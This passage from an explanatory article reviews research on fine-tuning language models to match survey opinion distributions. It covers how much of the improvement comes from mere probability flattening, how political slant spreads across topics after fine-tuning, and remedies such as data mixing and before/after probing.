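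Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B directly on survey answers. For each Pew question, the model was trained to match the probability of each answer letter to the share of Americans who chose that answer. The loss has the same form as in training on a community's posts, with shares of answers in place of word frequencies. Jo measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Training on all topics reduced the average distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13.

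Then he trained on one of eight topics at a time, including religion, the environment, gender and politics. Training on any topic improved the match on the others, with one exception. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Some of the religion questions are also about politics or gender, so the topics overlap.

The model's free text showed no discernible change. Jo compared 100 answers to each of eight questions, including one on the death penalty and one on universal healthcare. This test used the model trained on all topics, so the result can't be due to training on one topic failing to affect others. The test was small, but it suggests that the model learned how people answer surveys without adopting new positions in its writing.

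The model may have learned, in large part, that people disagree. Suppose that 40%, 35% and 25% of people choose the three answers to a question about the environment, and an untrained model gives them 90%, 8% and 2%. Taking the square root of each of the model's probabilities and rescaling gives 69%, 21% and 10%. This is much closer to the human answers, although the model has learned nothing about the environment and still ranks the answers in the same order. A model could learn from questions about religion to spread its probabilities more evenly, and then do so on every topic.

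In Jo's baseline, applying the same flattening to every question reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from training. The trained model also became less certain and less accurate on most of the factual MMLU subjects that Jo compared. The larger gains between related topics suggest that it learned something about opinions too. One could measure how much by comparing each single-topic model with a flattened version of the original instead of the original itself.

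Training on multiple-choice letters therefore seems to have different effects from training on prose. In Graham and colleagues' study, training on written answers about economics changed both essays and multiple-choice answers on other topics. But the models differ enormously in size, so the format may not be the only reason.

### What limits the spread

In the economics study, the slant weakened on everyday subjects and nearly disappeared on hobbies. A conversational tone reduced it in written answers. In Gemma, halving the size of the trainable add-on made the update weaker and reduced the left-leaning shift from 0.09 to 0.06.

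Graham and colleagues tested only one remedy, mixing in ordinary data. They added 200 everyday and programming questions, with answers from the original GPT-4.1, to the 200 economics answers. The right-leaning shift fell from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant on only two of the ten topics. The left-leaning shift fell from +0.20 to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's own leftward lean, which counteracts the right-leaning slant but reinforces the left-leaning one. Chen and colleagues' result with 2% slanted data is another reason not to rely on dilution, at least for overtly political answers.

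Nobody seems to have combined mixing with InhibitFT, or tried InhibitFT on material as dry as the economics answers. Developers can also question a model about crime, health and the environment before and after training it on something else. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing what causes the shifts. But it only detects shifts on the topics developers think to include, a limitation Graham and colleagues acknowledge in their own measure of breadth.
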